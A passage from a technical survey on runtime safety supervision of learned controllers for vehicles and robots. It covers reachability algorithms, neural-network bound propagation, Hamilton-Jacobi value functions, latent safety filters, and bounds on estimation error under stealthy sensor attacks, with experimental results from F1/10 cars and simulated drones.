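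2. For each face, it estimates how far the face could move in that step and marks out a neighbourhood of that width.
3. It recalculates the rates of change within the neighbourhoods, since a state may speed up as it moves. If a face now moves outwards instead of inwards, or its estimated movement has doubled, the computer rebuilds the neighbourhood.
4. It finds the earliest time at which any face could leave its neighbourhood, moves every face by the most it could travel in that time, and so gets the next box.
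5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the boxes cover the whole horizon. If time remains before the deadline, it halves the desired step and starts again from the first box.

Repeating the calculation with smaller steps tightens the bound, as the vehicle's one-second test shows. In a slightly simplified version, a single one-second step treats the vehicle as travelling at its highest possible final speed, 10.5 m/s, throughout. The front of the box then reaches 11 m and touches the wall. With two half-second steps, the front reaches 10.875 m, and with four quarter-second steps it reaches 10.81 m. The exact answer is 10.75 m. The first pass therefore rejected a command that satisfies the one-second test, and the second pass corrected the mistake.

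Every complete pass gives a valid over-approximation, so the supervisor can use the latest one whenever time runs out. This makes the method an *anytime* algorithm. Bak and colleagues also showed that every pass finishes, because each step covers at least half the desired time. Musau and colleagues' version estimates that the next pass will take twice as long as the last one, adds a margin, and stops if that would exceed the remaining time.

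Smaller steps do not eliminate the wrapping effect and can make it worse. When a square makes a quarter turn, the box computed to contain it doubles in width if the computer draws a new box around the rotated old one every 45 degrees, but grows almost fivefold if it does so every degree. Bak and colleagues accepted poor accuracy over long horizons in return for speed.

On a simulated pendulum, they compared their method with an older one that fits an ellipsoid inside the recoverable set at design time. They report that the new method enlarged the untrusted controller's operating region by 227%, close to the maximum of 247% found in simulations. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) describes running the algorithm on ARM processors and Atmel AVR microcontrollers, the first time anyone had computed such sets in real time on embedded hardware.

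### The F1/10 experiments

Musau and colleagues adapted the algorithm to the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car with a lidar, cameras and a small onboard computer. The car received a new command 20 times a second. In each control period, the supervisor had 25 ms to compute where the car could be during the next second if the command did not change. They chose one second based on how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. If the computed region touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the fallback controller took over and kept control until the main controller had proposed safe commands for 1.5 s.

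The experiments used three main controllers. A path follower kept to the centre of the track, a gap follower steered towards the widest opening, and a neural network used camera images to imitate the path follower. In simulation, each drove at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, with and without obstacles, and with two different numbers of cars on the track. Each controller completed five one-minute runs per combination without the supervisor and five with it, for a total of 60 runs in each condition. The table gives the total collisions and the average share of commands that the reachability test classified as safe.

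| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no supervisor | Runs with a collision, supervisor | Commands judged safe, no supervisor | Commands judged safe, supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 72% | 73% |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 74% | 28% |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 56% | 54% |

The supervisor cut the total from 81 collisions to 22, but it made the gap follower worse. All ten of the gap follower's collisions with the supervisor came from the races at 0.5 m/s with fewer cars, where it crashed in every run. It had no collisions in those races without the supervisor. The fallback may have caused the crashes. It was a cautious version of the gap follower that drove at no more than 0.3 m/s, so the opposing cars, which drove at 0.5 m/s, could have hit it from behind. But the same fallback led to no collisions when the gap follower's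 set speed was higher, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Musau and colleagues assumed that their unverified fallback was safe because they wanted to study the switching test. They acknowledge that the car could enter a state from which every path leads to a collision. The mathematical guarantee covers their reachable sets but not the complete system. By contrast, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, require a formally verified fallback.

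In later runs, Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions by making the horizon much longer. The fallback then drove much more often, as expected, because the test holds the proposed command over the whole horizon.

The computation was fast enough on average, but its running time had no guaranteed maximum. On the laptop that ran the simulations, it took about 15 ms and exceeded its 25 ms limit in nearly 3% of checks. Most overruns probably did no harm, since the control period was 50 ms. But the car ran ordinary Linux, which may interrupt a program at any moment, rather than a real-time operating system, which can reserve processor time for urgent tasks. The researchers could report only the longest times they observed, and other checks could take longer.

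### How caution shows on a real track

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, tested four learned controllers with the same kind of supervisor. In simulation, 93 of 1,440 runs ended in a collision, while none of the 80 runs on the physical car did.

In the hardware runs, the learned controllers drove for only 9–26% of the time, depending on the controller, its speed and the computing budget, and the fallback drove for the rest. Although the hardware result looks better than the simulated one, the 80 runs are therefore better evidence about the fallback than about the supervisor's ability to manage a learned controller. Even for this track, which had no obstacles, the runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to 3.7% per run.

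Part of the reason was that the networks had learned in simulation and drove worse in reality, but the main reason was that most of the track was less than a metre wide. At 1 m/s, a car that holds its steering angle for a second travels a metre, which near a bend will often take it into a wall. A competent controller would have steered away long before then. The supervisor only needed to check whether the fallback could still avoid the wall if it took over one control period later, which is a much easier condition to meet.

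Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) write in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that existing designs are well known to be overly conservative and can in principle still allow safety violations. The F1/10 supervisor has both faults. Its prediction holds the command fixed for one second, which exaggerates the danger on a bend and underestimates it when the fallback needs more than a second to stop the car.

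### When the plant model is wrong

A reachable set is only as reliable as the model used to compute it. Engineers can allow for an inaccurate model by giving its parameters as ranges. To measure the drawback of doing so, Musau and colleagues widened the ranges for the car's motor and acceleration in steps and recorded how often the neural network stayed in control over more than 6,000 one-minute runs.

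When the supervisor knew the car's exact position, the network drove 80% of the time whether the supervisor allowed for no parameter uncertainty or 10%. The network's share fell to 63% at 20% uncertainty and 45% at 30%. It fell much further when the supervisor also had to estimate the position from sensor data, from 77% with no parameter uncertainty to 18% at 40% and under 2% at 45%, by which point the typical reachable set had grown about 240-fold. Two errors that are tolerable separately can together make a supervisor useless, so an engineer should test their combined effect before deciding which one to reduce.

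Another option is to update the model during operation. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) estimates a set of possible models from a small car's recent movements, giving less weight to older data. The reachable sets computed from these models are large at first, when there is little data on the car, and shrink as more arrives. When the researchers put a 2 kg load on the car, these sets still contained its actual movements, while those from an ordinary least-squares model did not. However, the test predicted only three steps ahead, and the method still needs a bound on the noise. It also can't adapt to a change until that change affects the car's recorded movements. If the car cruises onto a wet road without braking, for example, its recent movements contain no information about how much its braking has weakened.

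### Obstacles that move

Unlike a wall, another car moves, so it needs its own reachable set. Musau and colleagues assumed that the supervisor knew the other cars' current speed and direction, and that both would stay constant for the next second. They could allow for measurement errors by using ranges of values, which made little difference unless the cars were close together. But these ranges don't account for a driver who suddenly swerves.

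The safest assumption is that the other car may do anything it physically can. If it can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², its position is uncertain by 2.5 m in either direction after one second and by 10 m after two. On a busy road, a supervisor that allowed for all this would hardly let the vehicle move. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) estimates which control actions the obstacle has been using recently and propagates a zonotope under those actions. If the other driver has stayed within 1 m/s², the uncertainty after two seconds is only 2 m. The prediction is valid as long as the driver keeps to that range, so the supervisor can let the vehicle drive but no longer protects it against sudden manoeuvres.

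The definition of a collision can also make the safety check more conservative. Musau and colleagues include an obstacle's whole predicted path in the unsafe set, regardless of when the obstacle will reach each point. Suppose a car is driving 5 m ahead of the small vehicle, both at 10 m/s. Over the next second each covers 10 m and their paths overlap, so the command fails the safety check even though the gap between them stays the same.

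### Letting the command change: RusTReach

*Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation* (Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez et al., 2025) addresses both sources of false alarms. Its software, RusTReach, is a Rust version of the anytime algorithm. RusTReach compares the positions of the vehicle and each obstacle at the same moment, so a car ahead that keeps its distance causes no alarm. It also updates the command at each step instead of holding it fixed. It gives the neural network the centre of the current box and uses the network's output to compute the next box.

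In RusTReach, the network steers towards a destination. RusTReach tries up to five nearby destinations along the planned route, starting with the one that makes the most progress, and chooses the first one for which the reachable set avoids every obstacle. If none of them qualifies, RusTReach does not switch to a separate fallback, so something outside the system has to intervene.

Potteiger and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone with 12 state variables, using a one-second horizon in a neighbourhood of houses and a two-second horizon in a narrow corridor. They ran the calculations on a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer. The table shows how many of 1,000 trips failed in each setting.

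| Setting | Command held fixed | Command recomputed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood, fixed obstacles | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood, moving obstacles | 149 | 66 |
| Corridor, fixed obstacles | 539 | 118 |
| Corridor, moving obstacles | 988 | 183 |

A failure could be a collision, a trip that took too long, or a moment when the software found no safe destination. In the corridor, many of the failures with a fixed command were false alarms of the last kind. Recomputing the command therefore helped most where space was tight, which is also where the F1/10 supervisor had been too cautious. Choosing a destination took 8–40 ms on average, within the 100 ms control period, and the software missed its deadline in fewer than 0.1% of periods. In the neighbourhood with fixed obstacles, the drone reached its goal in 18 s on average, compared with 31 s for an earlier method that drew a circle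 around all the states the drone might ever reach.

RusTReach gains this accuracy by giving up the guarantee. The software treats the measured state as exact, so the first box has zero width. Later boxes contain many states, but the network gives its command only for the one in the middle. If the small vehicle could be anywhere from 10 to 12 m from the wall, its network might brake at 10 m, coast at 11 m and accelerate at 12 m, and RusTReach would use only the command to coast. The true state could then leave the computed set, and with moving obstacles 7–18% of the drone's trips still failed. To restore the guarantee, the supervisor would have to bound every command the network could give for any state in the box, which it can't do while treating the network as a black box.

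## Bounding future states when a neural network is in the loop

To restore the guarantee that RusTReach gives up, the supervisor has to analyze the network's internals and bound its future commands. If the network issues 20 commands a second, the supervisor has only the first of the 20 commands in a one-second horizon. Each later command depends on the vehicle's state at that time, so uncertainty about the state makes the command uncertain, which in turn affects the next state.

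A supervisor with a simple fallback can often avoid bounding future states with the network in the loop, because it needs to predict the system's behavior under the learned controller for only one control period before it calculates the stop. Engineers need the harder calculation to prove at design time that a learned controller is safe, or to check a fallback that itself contains a network. A supervisor can also use it to decide whether the network could resume control without another takeover.

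### Passing a range through a network

A ReLU network consists of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. Suppose the small vehicle's network has one input, the distance d to the wall in metres, and two such units:

h₁ = max(0, d − 10)

h₂ = max(0, d − 11)

u = 2h₁ − h₂ − 2

The output u is the commanded acceleration. The network brakes at 2 m/s² when the wall is 10 m away, coasts when it is 11 m away, and accelerates at 1 m/s² when it is 12 m away. (A real network would also use the speed.) If the wall may be anywhere from 10 to 12 m away, the true range of commands is −2 to 1 m/s².

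*Interval arithmetic* finds the lowest and highest value of each unit separately. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The lowest command combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 0 − 1 − 2 = −3. The highest is 4 − 0 − 2 = 2. The computed range, −3 to 2, contains the true one but is two-thirds wider. Interval arithmetic allows for the combination of h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, which no distance produces. Such errors accumulate in a network with several layers.

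*Linear relaxation*, which CARRL also uses, keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. The first unit stays on throughout this range, so h₁ is exactly d − 10. The second switches on at 11 m, so the computer encloses its bent line between two straight ones, d − 11 and (d − 10)/2. Substituting these gives

1.5(d − 10) − 2 ≤ u ≤ d − 11

Over the whole range, u therefore lies between −2 and 1, and these bounds are exact. Bounds for larger networks rarely are, and how tight they are depends on the choice of lines. With zero as the lower line for h₂, the upper bound on u would have been 2. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, works backwards from the network's output to its input, and a later version called α-CROWN adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds.

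*Star sets* can give the exact set of outputs for any ReLU network by splitting the input set wherever a unit could be either on or off. Splitting the example at 11 m gives commands from −2 to 0 on the near side and from 0 to 1 on the far side. But each uncertain unit can double the number of sets, so 20 of them can produce over a million. A faster, approximate version keeps a single star and adds linear bounds on each uncertain unit.

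### How errors grow around the loop

Even tight bounds on the command can give loose bounds on future states if the analysis doesn't track which command belongs to which state. Suppose a different controller sets the vehicle's speed once a second so that the vehicle covers half the remaining distance to the wall in the next second. The vehicle never reaches the wall, and if it starts 10–12 m away, the true range of distances shrinks to 5–6 m, then 2.5–3 m, then 1.25–1.5 m.

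A computer that stores the distance and the travel as separate intervals subtracts a travel of 5–6 m from a distance of 10–12 m and gets 4–7 m. The 4 m lower bound comes from pairing the nearest vehicle with the speed of the farthest one. The next two steps give 0.5–5 m and then −2 to 4.75 m, so the calculation predicts a possible crash in the third second. If the computer instead records the travel as d/2, subtracting it from d gives the exact range at every step.

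### What current tools can prove

The annual ARCH-COMP competition runs verification tools on a shared set of neural-network controllers. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, while vision-language-action models have billions of parameters. The table shows how long three of the tools, all run on the same 64-core server, took to prove that a controller met its requirement.

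| Benchmark | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 1 s | Not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
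| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The fourth tool, immrax, solved the cruise-control problem in 0.12 s, but it assumes that the network reacts continuously rather than at fixed intervals. Three of the tools also found a flight in which the airplane benchmark's controller broke its limits, each in less than seven seconds.

A system may be safe even when a tool fails to prove it. Simulations of the docking spacecraft looked stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computed grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this benchmark to its nonlinear speed limit. The cart-pole benchmark is hard because its controller issues 500 commands in ten seconds, and each one can add error. CORA solved it only after the starting range of each of the four variables was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of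 the original set of starting states.

CORA took 180 times as long on the navigation network trained on single points as on the one trained on whole sets of inputs. By contrast, a year of work on the tools barely changed which problems they could solve, although JuliaReach became about two to four times faster on several.

These times are only a rough guide to how long the tools would take at runtime. The tools had to cover a wide range of starting states, while a supervisor would start from the much smaller set that its sensor error allows.

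### Running the calculation online

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a faster method for graphics processors (GPUs). In each control period, CROWN first bounds the network's command as a linear function of the state. A Taylor model then carries the state and the command together through the plant's equations until the next command. Earlier tools that combined CROWN with Taylor models usually converted the result to intervals between the two steps, which causes the error in the half-distance example. The new method saves time by using Taylor models with only linear terms and a few quadratic ones.

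On a desktop GPU, bounding two seconds of flight took 0.20 s for a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables, compared with 0.14 s for a single quadrotor. The swarm's computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those sampled from 100,000 random simulations, which slightly underestimate the true ranges. For a simulated ten-joint arm with 40 variables, the computed range for the arm's tip was 1.8 to 2 times as wide as the sampled range.

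The method can run online at moderate speeds. A planner using it made about ten plans a second while a real robot arm pushed a T-shaped object. A 0.14 s calculation is too long for the small vehicle's 50 ms control period, but shorter ones would fit. In one test, the basic version took 2 ms. Splitting the starting set into eight parts raised this to 5 ms but cut the volume of the resulting set by 70%.

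The method is less ready to serve as a supervisor. The arm experiment was a demonstration without collision statistics, and its guarantee applies to a learned model of how the object moves, which may be wrong. The planner only penalises plans whose reachable sets touch an obstacle, whereas a supervisor would have to reject them. Long horizons also remain difficult. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon fivefold for a quadrotor with a neural controller, 42% of the runs produced infinitely large sets, and splitting reduced this only to 24%.

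### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The methods so far propagate a set of states forwards from the present. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* works backwards from the crash and treats the problem as a game in which the control maximizes the vehicle's smallest distance to the wall and the disturbance minimizes it. The *value function* V(x, τ) is that smallest distance over the next τ seconds, starting from state x, if both play optimally.

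Suppose the small vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² and the disturbance can reduce that by up to 0.5 m/s². If τ is long enough for the vehicle to stop, V is d − v²/9. At 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall, V is 0.9 m, so the vehicle can stop at least 0.9 m from the wall. At the same speed and 11 m from the wall, V is −0.1 m, and the disturbance can force a crash. The states where V is positive form the largest recoverable set under these disturbances.

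For most plants there is no such formula, so a computer fills in V on a grid of states. With no time remaining, V is simply the present distance g(x). The computer then steps backwards in time:

V(x, τ + Δ) = min{ g(x), maxᵤ min_w V(x′, τ) }

Here x′ is the state Δ seconds later under command u and disturbance w. As Δ shrinks, this becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which gives the method its name. V is computed before runtime and stored in a table. At runtime, the supervisor looks up V for the predicted next state and allows the proposed command if V exceeds zero by some margin. Otherwise it uses the same table to choose a fallback, the command that leads to the highest V.

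The table grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With about 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million entries. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) reports computing a table of this size in under two seconds on a GPU. Six variables need a trillion entries, or about four terabytes, and a drone with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴ entries.

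Lin and colleagues also adapted the Hamilton-Jacobi game to learned controllers. The network's command for the measured state sets the control, and an adversary chooses the measurement error. If the network is too complex to analyse exactly, CROWN bounds its command at each grid point. For a plant as small as their simulated rover, which has three state variables, this grid-based method is a better choice than NNV, a tool that uses star sets and zonotopes. NNV's estimate of the dangerous region was 1.9 times as large as the Hamilton-Jacobi estimate at a horizon of 0.5 s and 3.2 times as large at 2.5 s, partly because NNV enclosed the set in a new box at every step. NNV took 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton-Jacobi method took about 27 s on one GPU.

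### Learned value functions

DeepReach replaces the table with a neural network that estimates V for any state and remaining time. Training penalises the network by how much its output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states. This needs no grid, so it can handle more variables. But *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the penalty treats errors in both directions alike. Overestimating V may allow a crash, while underestimating it makes the supervisor intervene needlessly.

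Givens and colleagues' method, ConDR, biases errors toward underestimating V, which is the safe direction. It computes V as the current distance minus a positive amount, and trains the network on a version of the equation shifted by a margin m. They prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation never exceeds the true V and is at most mτ below it. With a margin of 0.1 m/s and a two-second horizon, the vehicle would give up at most 20 cm of room. In tests on systems with up to 13 variables, ConDR classified fewer unsafe states as safe and had fewer collisions than DeepReach and another learned method.

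The trained network only approximates that exact solution. If its output violates the original equation by at most δ anywhere, an engineer can restore the guarantee over a horizon of T seconds by treating every state with V below δT as unsafe. But a finite number of samples can only estimate δ. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses a solver to search the whole continuous range of states for any where the error is too large. It adds those states to the training data and repeats the process until the solver proves that none remain. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a similar loop with mixed-integer programming. These proofs cover every case under the plant model, but they require heavy computation.

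### Checking a learned policy by sampling

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, accept a statistical check in exchange for speed. It relies on a formula for the number of random simulations:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + k)

Here ε is the largest acceptable share of failures, β is the chance that the samples were misleadingly good, and k is the number of quantities fitted to the samples. With ε = 10%, β = 0.1% and k = 1, N is about 158.

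They applied this to a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, in which a learned policy tries to overtake an opponent. Before the race, the computer simulates 158 pairs of nearby starting states and records how far each pair drifts apart. During the race, it simulates the policy from a grid of positions and certifies those from which the drone would succeed even with that much drift. If the drone is outside the certified region, the computer draws a ball around the nearest point on the region's edge and simulates 158 random starts inside it. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude them and tries again with new samples. The learned policy keeps control while the drone is inside a region that passes. Elsewhere, a model-based planner tries to steer the drone back into one.

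Across 500 simulated starts, this combination succeeded more often than the policy or the planner alone. It was too slow for real use, since each step took 126 ms on average on a desktop GPU and the control period was 100 ms.

The guarantee is also weak. A 10% failure rate is far too high for a car, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 15,800 simulations each time. Smith and colleagues stress that the bound applies to states drawn from the same distribution as the samples, not to the states the drone encounters in flight. If racing tends to lead the drone into the few bad states, it could fail much more often than the bound.

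### When the input is a camera image

The error in a position reading is a number, so engineers can put a limit on it. Specifying which images a camera might produce is much harder. A wall 10 m away looks 20% larger than one 12 m away, and a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel. Limits on pixel values loose enough to allow these changes would also allow images of almost anything.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, model the possible images by dividing a scene into pieces, such as the two links of a swinging arm, and specifying how each piece moves with the state. For a given range of angles, their method computes linear bounds on every pixel of each piece, then layers the pieces into one image. CROWN propagates these bounds through the controller and the plant to bound the next state.

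The tests of this method covered three simple simulated tasks, including cart-pole balancing. Bounding one image took from 0.12 s for the easiest task at 10 × 10 pixels to 26 s for the hardest at 100 × 100, and the state bounds loosened with each step. For now, this is a design-time method, and it needs a scene that separates into pieces with known movements, which rules out most roads. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) describes how to compute every image a camera could record from a continuous range of positions in a scene reconstructed from photographs. Neither method covers a dirty lens or fresh snow unless the scene model includes it.

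Lin and colleagues bound the error in the state that a network estimates from images, so their analysis does not have to include the images themselves. In one case, a simulated aircraft taxied at 5 m/s while a network estimated its position and heading from a wing camera. They used test images to set the error limits. With limits that covered up to 99.68% of the errors seen in testing, they proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 s, even if an adversary chose the errors within those limits. The proof failed with slightly wider limits, but they found other controller settings that remained safe.

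At 20 images a second, the remaining 0.32% would amount to one error beyond the limits about every 16 s. A single such error would rarely matter, because the proof already allows for the worst permitted error at every moment, but a lasting fault such as glare could matter a great deal.

Random testing is a poor substitute for this worst-case calculation. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a rover with random errors from every grid state, but the simulations missed many dangerous states that the calculation found. They also let the error limit grow by 10 cm for every second the rover drove in the dark and computed how long it could safely wait before switching on its headlights.

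### Safety filters in a learned latent space

Some hazards are hard to express as a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a robot arm from spilling a bag's contents or toppling objects. It uses a *world model*, a network that compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, called the latent, and predicts how an action will change the latent. People label examples as safe or failed, and a Hamilton-Jacobi value function is trained on the latent. *AnySafe* (2025) describes such a filter as a value function and a policy that steers the robot away from failure, and adds a way to change the definition of failure at runtime. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), a filter of this kind, running on an external GPU, helped a real humanoid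 robot avoid an obstacle.

Even a perfect value function on the latent would not guarantee safety in the real world, because the world model may give a safe and an unsafe state the same latent. If the latent omits a thin cable, for example, no filter that uses only the latent can respond to the cable. A filter with a threshold strict enough to reject the unsafe state will also reject the safe one.

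*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter must refuse to avoid accepting any recorded hazard. The method groups similar latents and actions into cells and counts the safe actions that share a cell with a recorded hazard. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions do, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 20% of safe actions. In a visual navigation task comparing three ways of using the safety labels, a filter with a separate encoder, trained only to recognize danger, refused fewer safe actions and let the robot reach more goals than a filter that shared the world model's latent.

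Conformal calibration also limits the chance that the filter accepts a hazardous action. A 1% limit requires at least 99 recorded hazards that were not used in training. The bound holds for any latent and even for a badly trained filter, which would refuse more safe actions. But it applies to each hazardous proposal, so if a controller made 100 of them, a filter at the 1% limit would accept one on average. The bound also depends on future hazards resembling the recorded ones and on the fallback working from every recoverable state.

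### What each method guarantees

| Method | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on the network combined with bounds on the plant | Every case | The plant model, error bound and disturbance limits are right |
| Value function on a grid | Every case, apart from grid error | The same, and the plant has few state variables |
| Image bounds from a scene model | Every case | Real images match the scene model |
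| Learned value function with a solver's proof | Every case | The plant model is right |
| Learned policy with sampled checks | A stated probability | States in use resemble the sampled ones |
| Latent filter with a conformal threshold | A stated probability | Hazards in use resemble the recorded ones |
| Learned value function or latent filter without such checks | None | |
| One network command per box, as in RusTReach | None | |

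A statistical bound can be better evidence than a guarantee for every case. A bound computed from real drives in a car with worn brakes would include their effect, which a proof omits if its plant model assumes good brakes. However, the bound provides little evidence about situations that did not occur in those drives. Engineers can combine the two by measuring errors on the real vehicle and using them to set the limits in the proof, as Lin and colleagues did with errors measured on simulated runway images.

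## Using input alarms to adjust the bounds on future states

A reachable set is reliable only if the error bound it starts from is correct. An input alarm indicates that this bound may be wrong, but the anomaly score doesn't measure the size of the error. In the heavy rain that Cai and Koutsoukos simulated, the estimated distance could be wrong by almost 11 m, whereas an unfamiliar billboard may trigger an alarm without affecting the estimate at all.

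The new bound must come from a source that the fault or the attacker does not affect. Suppose the vehicle measures its distance to the wall with a camera accurate to within 0.5 m and also carries a radar accurate only to within 2 m. When the input monitor raises an alarm about the camera, the supervisor can switch to the radar reading and a 2 m error bound. The stopping rule adds the error bound to its other terms, so the distance at which the fallback takes over rises from 11.2 m to 12.7 m.

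Enlarging the bound is a milder response than braking at every alarm. With the wall 60 m away, the larger bound changes nothing at first. A false alarm causes unnecessary braking only if it comes in the last few metres before the vehicle would have had to brake anyway. The engineer can therefore use a more sensitive input monitor than if each alarm triggered the fallback directly.

### Where a new bound can come from

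A vehicle without a second sensor can estimate its current state from the last trusted one. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) describes this as a typical form of recovery, in which a prediction from the plant model replaces the suspect reading. The prediction error grows with time, and *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses this growth to calculate how long an attack can last before the error exceeds what the plant can tolerate.

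For the small vehicle, a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s² would increase the position error from 0.5 m to 2 m in about 2.4 s. By then, its speed would be uncertain by 1.2 m/s and the intervention distance would be 15.4 m. A trusted speed sensor would prevent most of this growth. The starting state must also date from before the fault, so if the alarm comes a second late, only about 1.4 s remain before the error reaches 2 m.

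*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) relies on redundant sensors. It assumes an attacker who knows everything about the plant and its defences but can falsify at most s sensors. The computer leaves out each possible group of s sensors in turn and estimates the state from the rest. It discards any estimate that conflicts with the plant model or the sensors behind it. At least one of the omitted groups includes every falsified sensor, so at least one remaining estimate is always within a bounded error of the true state. The safety filter then looks for a command that is safe for every remaining estimate and as close as possible to the proposed command.

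If the small vehicle's camera and radar disagree and an attacker could have falsified either one, the supervisor has to keep both estimates and use the shorter distance. A third distance sensor would show which estimate is right, because any two sensors that agree must include an unaltered one. Without that redundancy, the supervisor may have no command that is safe for every estimate. For example, if one estimate puts a car at the left edge of a narrow road and the other puts it at the right edge, steering away from one edge could take it over the other.

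In a simulation by Tan and colleagues, an attacker falsified two of a wheeled robot's five measurements. Any three measurements were normally enough to determine the robot's state. The robot left its permitted corridor when it ran without the filter but stayed inside when it ran with the filter.

### How far an undetected error can grow

A supervisor that enlarges its bound only after an alarm has no protection against an attack that never triggers one. Its normal bound should therefore account for any error the checks would let through.

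Suppose the small vehicle has trustworthy wheel sensors. In every control period, a check compares the distance they record with the change in the camera's distance estimate, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 0.01 m. An attacker can then shift the estimate by 0.01 m per period undetected, which adds up to 1 m over the 100 periods in 5 s. Adding this to the usual 0.5 m gives an error bound of 1.5 m and an intervention distance of 12.2 m. After a minute the shift could be 12 m, so the vehicle regularly needs a fresh position from a source that the attacker can't alter. If it gets one every second, the shift never exceeds 0.2 m, and an intervention distance of 11.4 m is enough.

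A looser check lets an attacker move the position estimate much further without raising an alarm. If the engineer allows one false alarm an hour, the chi-squared check accepts residuals of up to 0.87 m. If the vehicle's estimator corrects its position by a fifth of each residual, an attacker who stays just below that limit can move the estimate by about 3.5 m every second.

Researchers have worked out similar bounds for linear plants in general. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (Escudero, Chong and colleagues, 2023) defines the "stealthy state reachable set" as all states the plant could reach while the attacker keeps the residual within the detector's limits. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes a security measure based on the shortest distance between the states an attacker can reach and the critical states.

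Escudero and colleagues also tried to use reachable sets to detect such attacks. In a simulation of three connected tanks, their monitor raised an alarm if the control commands left the range possible while the plant remained safe. They deliberately made the ordinary fault detector easy to evade. All three attacks pushed the plant out of its safe set. The new monitor detected two, about 17 and 30 s after the plant became unsafe, and missed the third. The likely reason is that the computed range was too large. Over-approximation, which makes a collision check more cautious, makes this kind of detector less likely to raise an alarm.

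A complete absence of alarms may also look suspicious, because a detector on a noisy plant normally raises occasional false alarms. In *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) therefore bound the estimation errors an attacker can cause while keeping the alarm rate exactly at its usual level. Because Gaussian noise has no upper limit, their bounds hold only with a chosen probability. They found that no finite bound exists for a plant that is unstable without its controller, and that one may or may not exist for a borderline plant. The small vehicle's position is borderline because an error in it neither grows nor shrinks by itself, so repeated small shifts add up without limit.

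Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, give a formula for stable plants. In normal operation, every measurement pulls the estimated state back towards the true one. An attacker who controls all the sensors removes that correction, and the error can then be as large as

G₁D + G₂ν

where D is the largest disturbance and ν is the detector's threshold. The factors G₁ and G₂ measure how strongly the system amplifies each of them. In an example with two state variables, the bound is 9.97 × 0.5 + 8.36 × 1.72, or about 19.4, compared with 1.22 in normal operation. A stricter threshold would reduce only the second term. The first is already four times the normal bound, because disturbances build up when no true measurement corrects them.

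A simulated attack drove the plant out of the safe set when a control barrier function filter used the normal bound, but not when it used the larger bound. Because an attack can go undetected, the filter has to keep the much larger margin all the time. Stafström and colleagues suggest an estimator that relies less on its sensors, which lowers the bound under attack but usually raises the normal one. They also found that engineers could often lower the alarm threshold by a quarter without many more false alarms.

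Engineers can also use such bounds to compare detectors more fairly than by their detection rates on known attacks. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes setting detectors to the same average time between false alarms, then comparing how much damage an undetected attacker could do.

### Predicting the safety margin instead

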